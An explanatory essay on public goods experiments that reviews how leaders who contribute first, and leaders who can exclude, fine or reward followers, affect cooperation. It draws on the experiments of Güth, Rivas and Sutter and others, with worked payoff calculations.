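# Leaders who can exclude or punish followers in public goods experiments, and what AI developers could use in their place

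## What is a public goods experiment, and what does a leader without power achieve in it?

A public goods experiment is a laboratory game in which each member of a small group receives tokens, worth real money at the end of the session, and decides how many to keep and how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Economists have run such games since the 1980s to study why people cooperate when they could benefit from others' contributions without making their own, as with taxes or shared work in a team. In some of these games, one member, the leader, pays in first while the others watch. Some experimenters also let the leader expel or fine members who give little. Games in which the leader has no such power are the baseline for judging what the power adds.

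### The payoff in one round

The tokens each member receives at the start of a round are the endowment, $e$. Write $g_i$ for the contribution of member $i$, $N$ for the number of members and $q$ for the marginal per capita return, which is what each member, the giver included, gets back from one token paid into the fund. Member $i$ then earns

$$\pi_i = e - g_i + q\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j$$

that is, the tokens kept plus an equal share of the multiplied fund. Experimenters set $q$ below 1, so that a giver gets back less than she paid, and above $1/N$, so that the group as a whole gets back more.

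Take four members, an endowment of 25 and a return of 0.4, the values in an experiment by Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. A token paid in costs the giver 1 and brings her back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the four members together collect 1.6. If every member gives either everything or nothing, the possible results are these (a free rider is a member who shares in the fund while paying in little or nothing):

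| Members who give all 25 | Each giver earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | – | 160 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 145 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 130 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 | 115 |
| 0 | – | 25 | 100 |

When all four give, each earns 40 tokens. A lone free rider earns 55 and leaves the other three with 30 each. Whatever the others do, a giver who switches to giving nothing gains 15 tokens, so a person who cares only about her own money gives nothing. Four such people end up with 25 each instead of 40. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't change this. Goodwill has no use in the last round, so none of them gives then. They can all foresee this, so goodwill has no use in the round before either, and so on back to the first.

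### Why groups start near half and then give less

Real groups do better than this, at least for a while. Eisenkopf and Kölpin, in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled individual decisions from experiments that lasted 10 to 20 rounds. In their regression, groups without a leader start by contributing about 49% of the endowment, and this share falls by nearly one percentage point per round. These groups contributed an average of 38% over all rounds.

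Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recover when the experimenter stops the game and restarts it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that players simply learn that giving doesn't pay. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) looked for the cause of the decline in people's preferences. They had 140 students in Zurich fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount (0 to 20 tokens) that the other three members of their group might give. The answers had consequences, because one randomly chosen member of each group had to contribute what her table specified. The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time, and stated in every round how much they expected the others to give.

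Of these students, 55% were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Another 23% were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Another 12% raised their contributions as others contributed more, up to a point, and then lowered them. The other 10% fitted no pattern. Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr had earlier used the same method and found 50% conditional cooperators and about a third free riders. The shares therefore vary with the sample, but conditional cooperators were the largest type in both.

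Free riders can cause contributions to decline, because conditional cooperators cut back when they notice others giving nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions can also decline without free riders, because the typical conditional cooperator gives somewhat less than she expects from the others. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and in almost every round they were lower than players had said they expected. Players then lowered their expectations. In a hypothetical group with no free riders, if every member gives 12.5 tokens in the first round and afterwards gives nine tenths of the group's average from the round before, the average falls to 4.8 by round ten.

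### A leader who only goes first

If people respond to what they expect of others, someone who gives visibly at the start might raise those expectations. In leading by example, one member with no power over the others contributes first, and the others see the amount before deciding simultaneously. The payoff formula is the same for everybody, so in a group of people who cared only about their own earnings, everyone would still give nothing, including the leader. In the standard design, the experimenter picks the leader at random, because people who volunteer to lead probably differ from the rest and any effect could then come from their character.

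Eisenkopf and Kölpin offer a small model of why going first could help. Members can give everything or nothing, and they dislike unequal results: earning less than others bothers them with weight $\alpha$, earning more than others with weight $\beta$. For some members $\beta$ is zero, and these free ride. A member whose $\beta$ exceeds $1-q$ (0.6 in the worked game) prefers giving to profiting from the others, provided she expects few enough free riders among them. When everyone decides at once, the largest share of free riders she will put up with is

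$$\hat{x} = \frac{q+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Once a leader has contributed everything, a follower is unsure about $N-2$ members instead of $N-1$, and the share of non-contributors she tolerates among them rises by the factor $(N-1)/(N-2)$. In a group of four, she is still unsure about two members, and the factor is 3/2. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.8$ (values picked only for illustration), the tolerated share rises from 11% to 17%.

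The pooled data point to a real, moderate effect. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found 48 candidate studies, of which 20 met their criteria, including a randomly drawn leader and the same groups throughout. They obtained complete individual data for 14 of these. Eleven of the 14 had also run groups without a leader, which allowed a comparison of 190 groups with a leader and 179 without. They estimate that a leader raises contributions by 12.7 percentage points of the endowment, or 11.0 after controlling for features such as group size and the return. Given the standard errors, a plausible range for the second figure is about 6 to 16 points.

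In the worked game, that is about three extra tokens from each member. When all four members contribute one more token each, everyone earns 0.6 tokens more, so the average member gains a little under two tokens. At the average contributions in the data, a member would earn 30.7 tokens in a leaderless group and 32.6 in a group with a leader. With full cooperation, each member would earn 40.

Contributions decline with a leader too, by about 0.4 points per round against 0.9 without one. That difference in slope is fragile, though: it loses statistical significance when Eisenkopf and Kölpin drop a single study, by Eisenkopf and Walter, which supplies 80 of the 369 groups. The higher level of giving with a leader survives the same check. (Eisenkopf was an author of three of the eleven studies, with 44% of the groups between them, so a replication resting on other laboratories' data would be worth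 having.)

Results vary widely between experiments. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's study-by-study figures, contributions with a leader rose from 14% to 37% of the endowment in Moxnes and van der Heijden's experiment in Norway, from 24% to 50% in Eisenkopf and Walter's, and from 40% to 52% in Güth and colleagues'. They fell from 56% to 49% in an experiment by Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann, and from 40% to 35% in one by Rivas and Sutter. The last result is hard to reconcile with that of Güth and colleagues, because Rivas and Sutter worked at the same institute and used the same group size, endowment and return. The leaderless groups in these two experiments also match in number, mean and spread, and may well be one sample counted twice in the pooled data.

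Leaders mostly raise contributions substantially where leaderless groups gave little, and have little or no effect where leaderless groups already gave half or more. Part of this pattern is presumably an artefact, because a control sample that happens to give unusually little makes the leader's effect look larger than it is, and an unusually generous one hides it. But groups that already give 50% or 70% also have less room to increase their contributions than groups that give 14%.

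### Why the example fades

The best-documented null result comes from Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*. At the University of Erfurt, they divided 96 students into 24 groups of four and gave half the groups a randomly drawn leader. Each group played ten rounds with an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Groups with a leader gave 9.64 tokens on average and groups without one gave 10.24, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.603).

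This result alone is too noisy to refute leading by example. With twelve groups in each condition and wide variation between groups, a rough 95% interval for the leader's effect runs from a loss of about 21 percentage points to a gain of about 15. That range includes the pooled estimate of an 11-point gain.

Gächter and Renner also paid players to predict each other's contributions, which helps show how the leader influences followers. In the first round, when followers had nothing else to go on, the leader's contribution strongly affected both what they expected of one another and what they gave. After that her influence weakened. One more token from the leader in the current round raised a follower's expectation of the other followers by 0.37 tokens, whereas one more token from those followers in the previous round raised it by 0.52. For any given expectation, followers gave about as much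 as players in leaderless groups did. So the leader seems to work by changing expectations and hardly at all by making people more willing to give. From the second round on, those expectations also depend on what the other followers actually gave, so it is hard for her to repair a group that starts badly.

### Who pays for the example

Followers give less than their leader for the same reason that contributions fall in groups without one. Most are imperfect conditional cooperators, and some are free riders who don't respond to the leader's example. In Erfurt, followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leader on average. Eisenkopf and Kölpin report that across all 14 pooled studies, leaders gave 59.6% of the endowment and followers 47.8%. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, a second meta-analysis by Eichenseer (2023), reports that followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave,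 which is nearly the same ratio.

Since all members draw the same share from the fund, whoever contributes most earns least. With the pooled averages in the worked game, the leader gives 14.9 tokens, each follower gives about 12, and the fund pays each of them 20.3. The leader finishes with 30.4 and a follower with a little over 33, a disadvantage Gächter and Renner call the leader's curse. A member of a leaderless group would earn 30.7, almost the same as the leader, so nearly all of the gain from the leader's example goes to the followers. Eichenseer likewise finds that leaders are usually no worse off than an average player without a leader.

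A selfish leader should give only if her followers respond strongly enough. An extra token from her returns 0.4 directly, plus 0.4 for every token it draws from others. If three followers each add $s$ tokens in response, she gets back $0.4(1+3s)$, which covers her token only if $s$ is at least 0.5. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's regressions give a slope of about 0.7, which would make giving profitable. That slope is probably too high, because it also reflects leaders giving more after seeing that their followers are generous. Combining Gächter and Renner's estimates (0.37 tokens of expectation per token from the leader, and roughly 0.9 tokens of contribution per token of expectation) gives a response nearer 0.34 within the round, so the leader recovers only about 0.8 of each token. Some of the rest may come back later, as followers react to each other's higher contributions. Still, it isn't surprising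 that the Erfurt leaders cut their contributions as the rounds went by.

Keeping the same leader raises contributions somewhat. In the pooled data, groups whose leader changed between rounds gave 13 to 17 percentage points less than groups with a fixed leader. Eichenseer also finds that rotating leadership is less effective.

### Exclusion and punishment

A leader who can only set an example can respond to a free rider only by giving less herself. This costs the followers who gave in full as much as it costs the free rider. Experimenters have added two powers, exclusion and punishment, that let her act against one member and spare the rest.

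Exclusion power is the right to shut a member out of the group and its common fund for a time. In the worked game, a lone free rider earns 55 tokens in a round. If she is excluded from the next round and the rules let her keep her endowment, she earns only 25. Güth and colleagues tested leading by example with and without this power. Punishment means lowering another member's earnings, usually at some cost to the punisher. In the worked game, a fine of more than 15 tokens, if it were sure to be imposed, would outweigh what a member gains by giving nothing instead of everything. Exclusion and punishment are both called sanctions.

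Either power changes the payoffs, whereas a leader's example changes only what people expect. Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann let leaders punish in some groups and reward in others, and found that both raised contributions more than leading by example alone. An experimenter can also give the same powers to every member of the group instead of to one leader. Neither power is limited by definition to use on free riders.

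## How much does the power to exclude add to a good example?

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Güth and colleagues, which compared groups without a leader, groups whose leader could only set an example by contributing first, and groups whose leader could also exclude a member. Over the first 16 rounds, members gave an average of 40% of their endowment without a leader, 52% with a leader who could only set an example, and 83% with a leader who could also exclude. The example therefore raised contributions by about 12 percentage points, and the power to exclude raised them by about 31 more.

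### The exclusion rule

Students in Jena, Germany, played 24 rounds of the worked game (25 tokens each, a return of 0.4) in fixed groups of four. In groups with a fixed leader, the experimenters drew one member at random, who then contributed first in each of the first 16 rounds. *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) includes the instructions for the groups with exclusion power. They call the leader the "early contributor", a neutral label that doesn't hint that players should follow her.

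In a round with exclusion power, the leader contributes first. The three followers see the amount, then decide simultaneously and privately how much to give. The leader then sees what each follower gave and may exclude at most one of them from the next round. The excluded member keeps her 25 tokens for that round, receives nothing from the fund, and rejoins the group in the round after. The leader pays no fee to exclude someone, and nobody can exclude the leader.

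Exclusion can still reduce what the remaining members earn, because one fewer person can pay into the fund. If three members each give 25 tokens, they earn 30 each, whereas four would earn 40 each. But if the excluded member would have given nothing, her absence doesn't reduce the others' earnings.

At the end of every round, all members learned what each of the others had given, in groups with and without a leader, so free riders were just as visible where nobody could exclude them. If all players cared only about their own money, the power to exclude would change nothing, because the leader would expect every follower to give zero and would have no reason to care who was in the group.

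### What the power added

Having a leader who gave first added about 3 tokens to the average member's contribution, and giving that leader the power to exclude added another 7.7. Over rounds 1 to 16, members gave an average of 10.04 tokens in leaderless groups, 13.1 tokens (52.4% of the endowment) in groups with a fixed leader without power, and 20.78 tokens in groups with a leader who could exclude. Each average comes from 14 groups. The first and third averages are from the data as Rivas and Sutter reprint them, and the second is from Eisenkopf and Kölpin, who had the raw data.

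These differences are uncertain because there were so few groups. In Rivas and Sutter's regression, members of groups with a leader who could exclude gave 10.9 tokens more than members of leaderless groups, with a standard error of 2.1. Combining this with the spreads between groups that Eisenkopf and Kölpin report gives a rough 95% interval of 3 to 12 tokens for what the power to exclude added to the example. The same calculation for the example alone gives an interval from a loss of 2 tokens to a gain of 8. So the power to exclude very probably raised contributions in this experiment, but the evidence that example alone raises them depends more on the pooled studies.

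Contributions also held up over time. They fell steadily in the leaderless groups but stayed at a high level through all 16 rounds where the leader could exclude. (Players knew that eight more rounds would follow, so these 16 rounds don't show how the threat works when the game is about to end.)

The power to exclude also removed most of the leader's disadvantage in earnings. Leaders without it gave 15.3 tokens and their followers 12.4, so the leader earned 2.9 tokens less per round than the average follower. Rivas and Sutter estimate that leaders who could exclude gave only 0.6 tokens more than followers, a gap they could not distinguish from zero. Their estimate controls for the group's contributions in the previous round, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but it's fairly clear that the gap was smaller when leaders could exclude.

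Higher contributions would be worth less if leaders had reached them by expelling people all the time. They didn't. Rivas and Sutter's regressions contain 27 fewer observations than 14 full groups would supply over 16 rounds, and these must be the rounds that excluded members sat out. That is about two exclusions per group. (The average of 20.78 appears to count excluded members as giving nothing; members who were actually playing gave about 21.4.)

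The average member of a group with an excluding leader earned roughly 36.7 tokens per round, allowing for the smaller fund in those 27 rounds. Contributions in the other groups imply earnings of 32.9 tokens with a leader who couldn't exclude anyone and 31.0 with no leader. Full cooperation would have paid 40. The leader's example alone therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between a leaderless group and full cooperation, and the example together with the power to exclude closed nearly two thirds.

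Güth and colleagues also rotated the leader's role among the members in some treatments, and found no significant difference from a fixed leader. By contrast, in the pooled studies of leading by example, groups with a changing leader gave 13 to 17 percentage points less than groups with a fixed one. With around 14 groups per treatment, Güth and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of that size, so their result is weak evidence that rotation is harmless.

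### The treatment that is missing

In this experiment, every member who could exclude also had to contribute first. Nobody could exclude without leading. A complete design would have four cells:

| | Nobody goes first | One member goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can exclude | 10.0 tokens | 13.1 tokens |
| One member can exclude | no such treatment | 20.8 tokens |

The right-hand column shows what the power to exclude adds to an example. The empty cell would show what the example adds to the power. In that cell, one member could exclude others but would decide at the same time as everyone else. Contributions would be about 17.7 tokens if the two effects add up, and about 20.8 if the example adds nothing once a member has the power. They might be far lower if followers accept exclusion only from someone they have seen give a lot.

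The closest evidence is a study of fines and rewards by Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann. They tested leaders who could fine or reward members, with and without the leader contributing first, and found that the leader's example did not add to the effect of the fines and rewards. If the same holds for exclusion, most of what an excluding leader achieves comes from the power to exclude. But it may not hold, because exclusion, unlike a fine, removes the member from the group.

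### Leaders who volunteer

A leader without power is a weak baseline if the experimenters forced her into the role. Rivas and Sutter therefore let members choose whether to lead, using the same laboratory and payoffs. In each round, any member of the group could volunteer within 60 seconds to contribute first, but doing so gave her no power over the others. If nobody volunteered, all four decided at the same time.

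All 17 groups had a volunteer in at least 13 of the first 16 rounds, and 11 groups had one in every round. Members gave 15.7 tokens on average, and those 11 groups gave the most.

Rivas and Sutter then took the record of who had led in which round and imposed it on 14 new groups, whose leaders therefore had not chosen the role. These groups gave 8.7 tokens, slightly less than groups with no leader. In another treatment, a randomly drawn leader contributed last, after seeing what the others had given, and this also made no significant difference.

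| Leader | Groups | Average contribution, rounds 1–16 | Implied earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, changing between rounds, no power | 14 | 8.7 | 30.2 |
| None | 14 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Fixed, contributes last, no power | 18 | 10.9 | 31.5 |
| Fixed, contributes first, no power | 14 | 13.1 | 32.9 |
| Volunteer, no power | 17 | 15.7 | 34.4 |
| Fixed, contributes first, can exclude | 14 | 20.8 | about 36.7 |

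(The leaderless groups in this comparison are those of Güth and colleagues. Rivas and Sutter say so openly, which all but confirms the suspicion that the pooled data on leading by example count these 14 groups twice.)

How much the power to exclude adds depends considerably on the leader used for comparison. It adds about 12 tokens compared with the imposed, changing leaders, 7.7 compared with the fixed leader and only 5 compared with volunteers. Volunteer leaders without this power produced about half the gain over leaderless groups that leaders with it did. That estimate is uncertain, since groups with volunteers gave 4.9 tokens more than leaderless groups in Rivas and Sutter's regression, with a standard error of 2.4.

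Rivas and Sutter attribute the better results under volunteer leaders to the free choice of the role. Followers may respond more warmly to someone who chose to take the risk. A simpler explanation could be that generous people volunteer more often, so leaders assigned at random are less generous on average. The treatments cannot separate these explanations, which have different implications for a group that wants a good leader. None of the treatments combined a volunteer with the power to exclude, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up.

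### Votes on keeping the leader

Before round 17 and again before round 21, each group voted on whether to keep its leader for the next four rounds. The leader stayed only if all four members, including the leader, voted yes. Otherwise, the group played those rounds without a leader, and no one could be excluded.

Of the 14 groups with a leader who could exclude members, eight (57.1%) kept her in the first vote and nine (64.3%) in the second. Six groups kept her both times, five once and three never. Because keeping a leader required a unanimous vote, these shares understate how popular the leaders were. If members had voted independently, nearly nine in ten would have had to vote yes to produce these results.

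Leaders without power did worse in these votes. Among Rivas and Sutter's groups with volunteers, 41.2% and then 58.8% agreed to keep allowing someone to lead. Where the leader contributed last, only 11.1% and then 16.7% agreed. Güth and colleagues report that only a minority of their groups installed a leader by vote. Since a majority of the groups with a fixed leader who could exclude did so, approval in their other treatments was presumably well below half.

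This seems to mean that people like a group that works, rather than that they like having a leader who can exclude. Rivas and Sutter pooled these votes with those from groups whose leader could give rewards, and found that each additional token in the other members' average contribution over rounds 1 to 16 raised the probability of a yes vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Once they took past contributions into account, whether the leader could exclude or reward made no measurable difference to the vote, and leaders were no keener on keeping the role than their followers.

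Contributions collapsed in groups that refused their leader, though the size of the drop has to be estimated. Over rounds 17 to 24, the 14 groups averaged 16.78 tokens and had a leader about 61% of the time. Groups that had never had a leader averaged 4.96 in the same rounds. If the groups that refused their leader also fell to about 5 tokens, those that kept theirs must have averaged about 24 of the possible 25. Each member would then have earned nearly 12 tokens more per round in a group that kept its leader.

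That figure overstates the effect of the refusal itself. The groups that refused had already been giving the least under their leader, and some of them would probably have kept giving little if she had stayed. A cleaner test would let all groups vote but follow the vote in only a random half of them, so that it could compare groups that voted the same way but had different leaders.

The money at stake was also small. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round from every four, at 6 euro cents per token, so a loss of 12 tokens per round came to about 70 cents over a four-round phase. Participants across Rivas and Sutter's six treatments earned about 14 euros for the whole session. People may well vote more carefully, or fight harder over who gets to lead, when more money is at stake.

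The second vote went slightly better than the first, and members were significantly more likely to vote yes. Rivas and Sutter suggest that some groups had learned the value of a leader by playing four rounds without one.

### Unequal endowments

*Leadership and cooperation in public goods experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2004) reported a first version of the experiment, so the data are more than twenty years old. Rivas and Sutter reprinted the exclusion data and ran no new groups with a leader who could exclude members, so their paper doesn't replicate the main result. The estimate of 31 percentage points thus comes from 112 students at one German institute, half in groups whose leader could exclude members and half in groups whose leader had no power. Within each group, all members had the same endowment and knew it.

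The power to exclude had a much less clear effect when group members had unequal endowments. Three of the four original experimenters, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), tested this in *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment*. Giving the leader this power did not significantly raise contributions. Having a leader still raised average contributions, but by less than in groups with equal endowments, and it made almost no difference when participants did not know how the endowments were distributed.

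Unequal endowments probably weaken the effect of the power to exclude. With the small samples usual in this work, a useful effect can fail to reach significance. But this power produced the largest gain in the original experiment, and an effect of that size should have been fairly easy to detect again.

One plausible reason is that the leader can no longer tell who deserves exclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that one follower has 15 tokens and another has 35, and both give 15, which is everything the first has but less than half of what the second has. A leader who sees only the contributions can't tell which follower was more generous. If generous members may be excluded anyway, the threat gives them little reason to stay generous.

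Knowing the endowments would solve only part of this problem, because the group would still have to agree whether a fair contribution means the same number of tokens from everyone or the same share of what each member has. If the leader gives 15 of her 25 tokens, she might expect the richer follower to give 15 as well, or to give 21, which is the same 60% share. With equal endowments, both rules give the same number, so followers in the original experiment could tell from the leader's contribution what a fair contribution from them would be.

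## Why does the threat of exclusion change what followers do?

A follower who gives nothing while the other three give everything earns 55 tokens in that round instead of 40. If she is then excluded for a round, she earns 25 instead of 40, which cancels her 15-token gain. So a follower who cares only about money would be indifferent between cooperating and giving nothing, even if she were certain to be excluded for it. Since members of these groups gave 83% of their endowment, the money at stake can be only part of the explanation.

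### How likely exclusion has to be

Suppose everyone else gives the full endowment $e$ in every round, and the leader excludes a follower who gives nothing with probability $p$. Giving nothing saves the follower $(1-q)e$ tokens now. A round outside costs her $(Nq-1)e$ tokens, the difference between what a full contributor earns inside the group and the endowment she keeps outside it. Free riding doesn't pay if

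$$p\,(Nq-1)\,e \ \ge\ (1-q)\,e \quad\text{or}\quad p \ \ge\ \frac{1-q}{Nq-1}$$

With four members and a return of 0.4, the numerator and denominator are both 0.6, so $p$ has to be 1. The Jena rules made exclusion a mild penalty. With the same return, a 0.2 chance of exclusion would be enough in a group of ten, as would a 0.5 chance in the group of four if exclusion lasted two rounds instead of one.

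Giving somewhat less than the others is much easier to deter than giving nothing. A follower who holds back 5 tokens gains only 3, but she would still miss the whole round if excluded, so a 0.2 chance of exclusion is enough to deter her.

| Tokens held back | Gain | Chance needed if the others give 25 | Chance needed if the others give 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.4 | 1 |
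| 15 | 9 | 0.6 | – |
| 25 | 15 | 1 | – |

The last column shows that the threat is weaker in a group whose contributions start low, because exclusion takes away only what the group would have provided. Where everybody gives 10 tokens, a follower excluded for a round loses 6 tokens instead of 15.

### What it costs to expel someone

*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) tells a parable about a tribe that decides to expel anyone who stays away from the hunt. The first offender argues that he has as much reason as anyone to join the next hunt, and that everybody will get more meat if he does. The tribe expels him anyway. His argument still matters, because followers will believe a threat of expulsion only if they think the leader will still want to carry it out after someone breaks the rule.

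In Jena, a leader who expected a free rider to go on free riding could expel him at no cost. Expelling a generous follower was expensive, because each token that follower would have contributed was worth 0.4 to every remaining member. A fine that the punisher has to pay for costs the same whoever the target is. If a leader had to pay 5 tokens to take 15 from a follower (numbers chosen only for illustration), she would pay 5 whether the follower had given everything or nothing.

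A leader can gain by expelling a follower who would have contributed something. She breaks even if the expulsion leads the others to contribute as many extra tokens over the following rounds as the expelled follower would have contributed.

*Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) provides the best estimate of this trade-off. Groups of 16 could vote to expel members permanently. Expelled members had been giving 4.82 of their 10 experimental dollars per round. Had they stayed, each would have given about 14 more dollars over the remaining rounds, worth 2.83 to every other member. Those who voted for an expulsion also paid 0.25. But after an expulsion, the remaining members' average contribution rose by about 0.86. With 14 members left, that added 12 dollars per round. If the increase lasted, each voter would recover her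 loss in about two rounds, even after subtracting her own higher contribution.

Evolutionary models, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more, also favour exclusion over fines. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) models competition between players who pay to exclude free riders and players who pay to fine them. Excluders made up about 60% of the population on average, and punishers about 40%, when the population was large, imitation was strong and only free riders were sanctioned.

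Part of that advantage comes from the model's assumption that the members present split the multiplied fund, so expelling a free rider leaves more for everyone else. If three of four members give 25 tokens each and the fund grows to 120, each of the four gets 30. With the free rider expelled, each of the remaining three gets 40. In Jena, by contrast, each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member whatever the size of the group, so expelling a free rider didn't directly increase what the others received. The model therefore probably overstates the case for exclusion where a free rider doesn't use up what the others provide.

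Exclusion also becomes less attractive if excluders must pay to identify free riders, or if free riders stay in the group for a long time before they are expelled. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) adds both features to a similar model. In its main example, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and excluders can spread among free riders only if they expel free riders by about the eighth round. Cooperation is highest when they expel them immediately. Leaders in Jena saw every contribution for free and could act after the first round.

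### Whom the leaders expelled

Leaders in Jena mainly expelled followers who gave less than the leader had. Rivas and Sutter estimate that each token a follower gave below the leader's contribution raised the follower's chance of exclusion by 0.4 percentage points. Once they took the leader's contribution into account, how the follower compared with other followers made no measurable difference. The two standards are hard to separate, though, because leaders and followers in the same group tended to give similar amounts. A few low contributors penalised people who had given a lot. Leaders did not become less willing to exclude over the rounds.

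The risk of exclusion seems to have been well below what the arithmetic requires for deterrence. In a group that gives everything, the risk would have to rise by four percentage points for each token held back, ten times the estimated increase. That estimate is for a typical follower, who gave nearly as much as her leader, and the risk probably rose faster for followers who gave much less. Extending the regression's curve under rough assumptions puts the risk at about 5% for a follower who gave 5 tokens less than her leader, but it would take a 20% risk to deter her. If a follower gave nothing and her leader gave 25, her risk would be somewhere between a quarter and two thirds, but exclusion would have to be certain to deter her.

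These figures are based on about 27 exclusions and could be quite inaccurate. If they are roughly right, a selfish follower could have earned more by giving less, as long as the others didn't react. Each group had only about two exclusions, so followers had little chance to learn the true risk and may have overestimated it.

Excluded followers gave more when they returned. In Rivas and Sutter's regression, they gave 2.0 tokens more than other members whose groups had contributed the same total in the previous round. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from about zero to 4 tokens. It may also be too high. The group's previous total was lower when only three members played, so the regression predicts too low a contribution for everyone in the round after an exclusion, including the returning member. Still, there is no sign that excluded members took revenge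 by giving less.

### The last round

Exclusion can deter followers only if there is another round to be excluded from. Selfish members give nothing in the last round, so anyone excluded from it loses nothing, and the threat can't deter anyone in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the threat fails from the first round on, just as goodwill does.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen avoid this problem for groups in which being outside hurts even when nobody inside contributes, perhaps because an outsider loses company or trade. In their model, nobody contributes in the last round, so the others lose nothing by expelling a member before that round, but she still suffers from being outside. The threat of expulsion is therefore believable, and if the harm to her exceeds her gain from free riding, it can sustain cooperation in all earlier rounds.

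Members in this model are willing to expel a free rider but have no positive reason to do so. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that "a little morality", a small satisfaction from expelling wrongdoers, is enough to make cooperation the only equilibrium. Some people seem to feel this satisfaction. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005), 16 groups that started with six members each could expel people for the rest of a ten-round game. They expelled four people after the tenth round, when this could no longer change anyone's earnings.

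In Jena, followers lost nothing by being outside a group where nobody gave, so this solution doesn't apply. The threat could work there only because followers expected the others to keep giving.

### Fear of being the lowest

Letting the leader exclude only one follower per round seems to weaken the threat. If all three followers give nothing and the leader picks one at random, each has only a one-in-three chance of being excluded.

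But the limit may also make followers compete. Suppose the leader gives 25 tokens and always excludes the follower who gives least, drawing lots if there is a tie. A place in the group is then worth at least 10 tokens per round, because each member gets that much back from the leader's contribution alone. If the three followers give equal amounts, each has a one-in-three chance of being excluded, which is an expected loss of at least 3.3 tokens. Giving one more token costs a follower only 0.6 tokens net and shifts the whole risk to the other two, so each wants to give slightly more than the lowest giver, and contributions rise. If the leader gave nothing and the followers gave very little, a place would be worth too little to compete for. The leader's example could therefore strengthen her power to exclude, though no treatment tested this.

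Consistent with such competition, Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that every expelled member had been the lowest or next-to-lowest contributor in her group in the round before she left. As average contributions rose, so did the amount a member had to give to be safe from expulsion. For example, someone who gave 8 of her 10 dollars was more likely to attract votes when the average was 9.5 than when it was 8. Competition explains the Jena results less well. Leaders there excluded nobody in about seven rounds out of eight, and they seem to have judged followers mainly against the leader's own contribution. A follower could see that amount before choosing her own, so she could protect herself by matching it, without guessing what the others would do.

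### Reassurance

Conditional cooperators may need reassurance more than deterrence. If a threat makes free riders contribute, conditional cooperators have less reason to expect low contributions. In the Jena groups with exclusion power, each token missing from the group's total in one round was associated with each member contributing 0.21 tokens less in the next. On that estimate, a follower who held back 25 tokens and stayed in the group would lose about 6 tokens in the next round because the others contributed less. Part of this link probably reflects lasting differences between groups rather than a reaction to the missing tokens. Rivas and Sutter found a similar link in groups whose leader couldn't exclude anyone, so exclusion power doesn't create this response, but it may reduce how often people have low contributions to respond to.

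The timing of contributions gives some evidence about fear and reassurance, but doesn't separate them. Cinyabuguma and colleagues had the same participants play a game without expulsion and then one with it. First-round contributions averaged 67% of the endowment in the first game and 83% in the second, before anyone had been expelled. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* likewise reports that the prospect of a later vote on punishment raised contributions before that vote. People should contribute more at this stage whether they fear a sanction themselves or expect others to fear it.

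In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, contributions collapsed in the last round, when no expulsion vote could follow. They fell much less in the last round of other experiments, in which groups had cooperated after talking to each other. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that relying on the threat had kept members from developing trust. The collapse is good evidence that contributions depended on the threat, but weaker evidence against the idea that the threat works by reassuring members that others will contribute. Once the threat disappears, conditional cooperators will expect others to give less, and will then give less themselves.

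### Dislike of being shut out

People may also mind exclusion itself, apart from the tokens they lose. This could explain why a small risk had a large effect. If being shut out felt as bad as losing another 15 tokens, a 50% chance of exclusion would deter complete free riding, and a 10% chance would deter a shortfall of 5 tokens.

The most useful evidence comes from votes that were too few to expel anyone. In two of the three expulsion treatments that Cinyabuguma and colleagues ran, each additional vote against a member who stayed raised her next contribution by 3% to 4% on average, even though the votes took no money from her. She might have read them as a warning or as disapproval. In two of the three treatments, the effect shrank toward the end of the game, when an expelled member would lose less in future earnings. That suggests people were mostly protecting their earnings, since disapproval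 should hurt about as much in a late round as in an early one.

In the Jena experiment, members knew each other only by number and exclusion lasted a single round, so they presumably disliked being excluded less than colleagues or friends would. A treatment in which excluded members sat out a round but still received their usual earnings would show how much of the threat's effect comes from this dislike alone.

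## Do fines and rewards in a leader's hands work as well?

Fines and rewards probably raise contributions too, but in the experiments closest to the Jena design, neither raised them as much as exclusion, which added 31 percentage points. Rivas and Sutter compared exclusion with rewards in the same laboratory, and exclusion raised contributions much more. The evidence on fines comes from other laboratories with different rules, so the comparison between fines and exclusion is much weaker.

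### A bonus for one follower

In another 19 groups in Jena, the leader could give a bonus instead of excluding someone. She still contributed first and, after seeing what each follower had contributed, could give one of them 10 tokens. If she did, she and the other two followers each paid 2 tokens. Rivas and Sutter added this charge because exclusion can also cost the rest of the group something.

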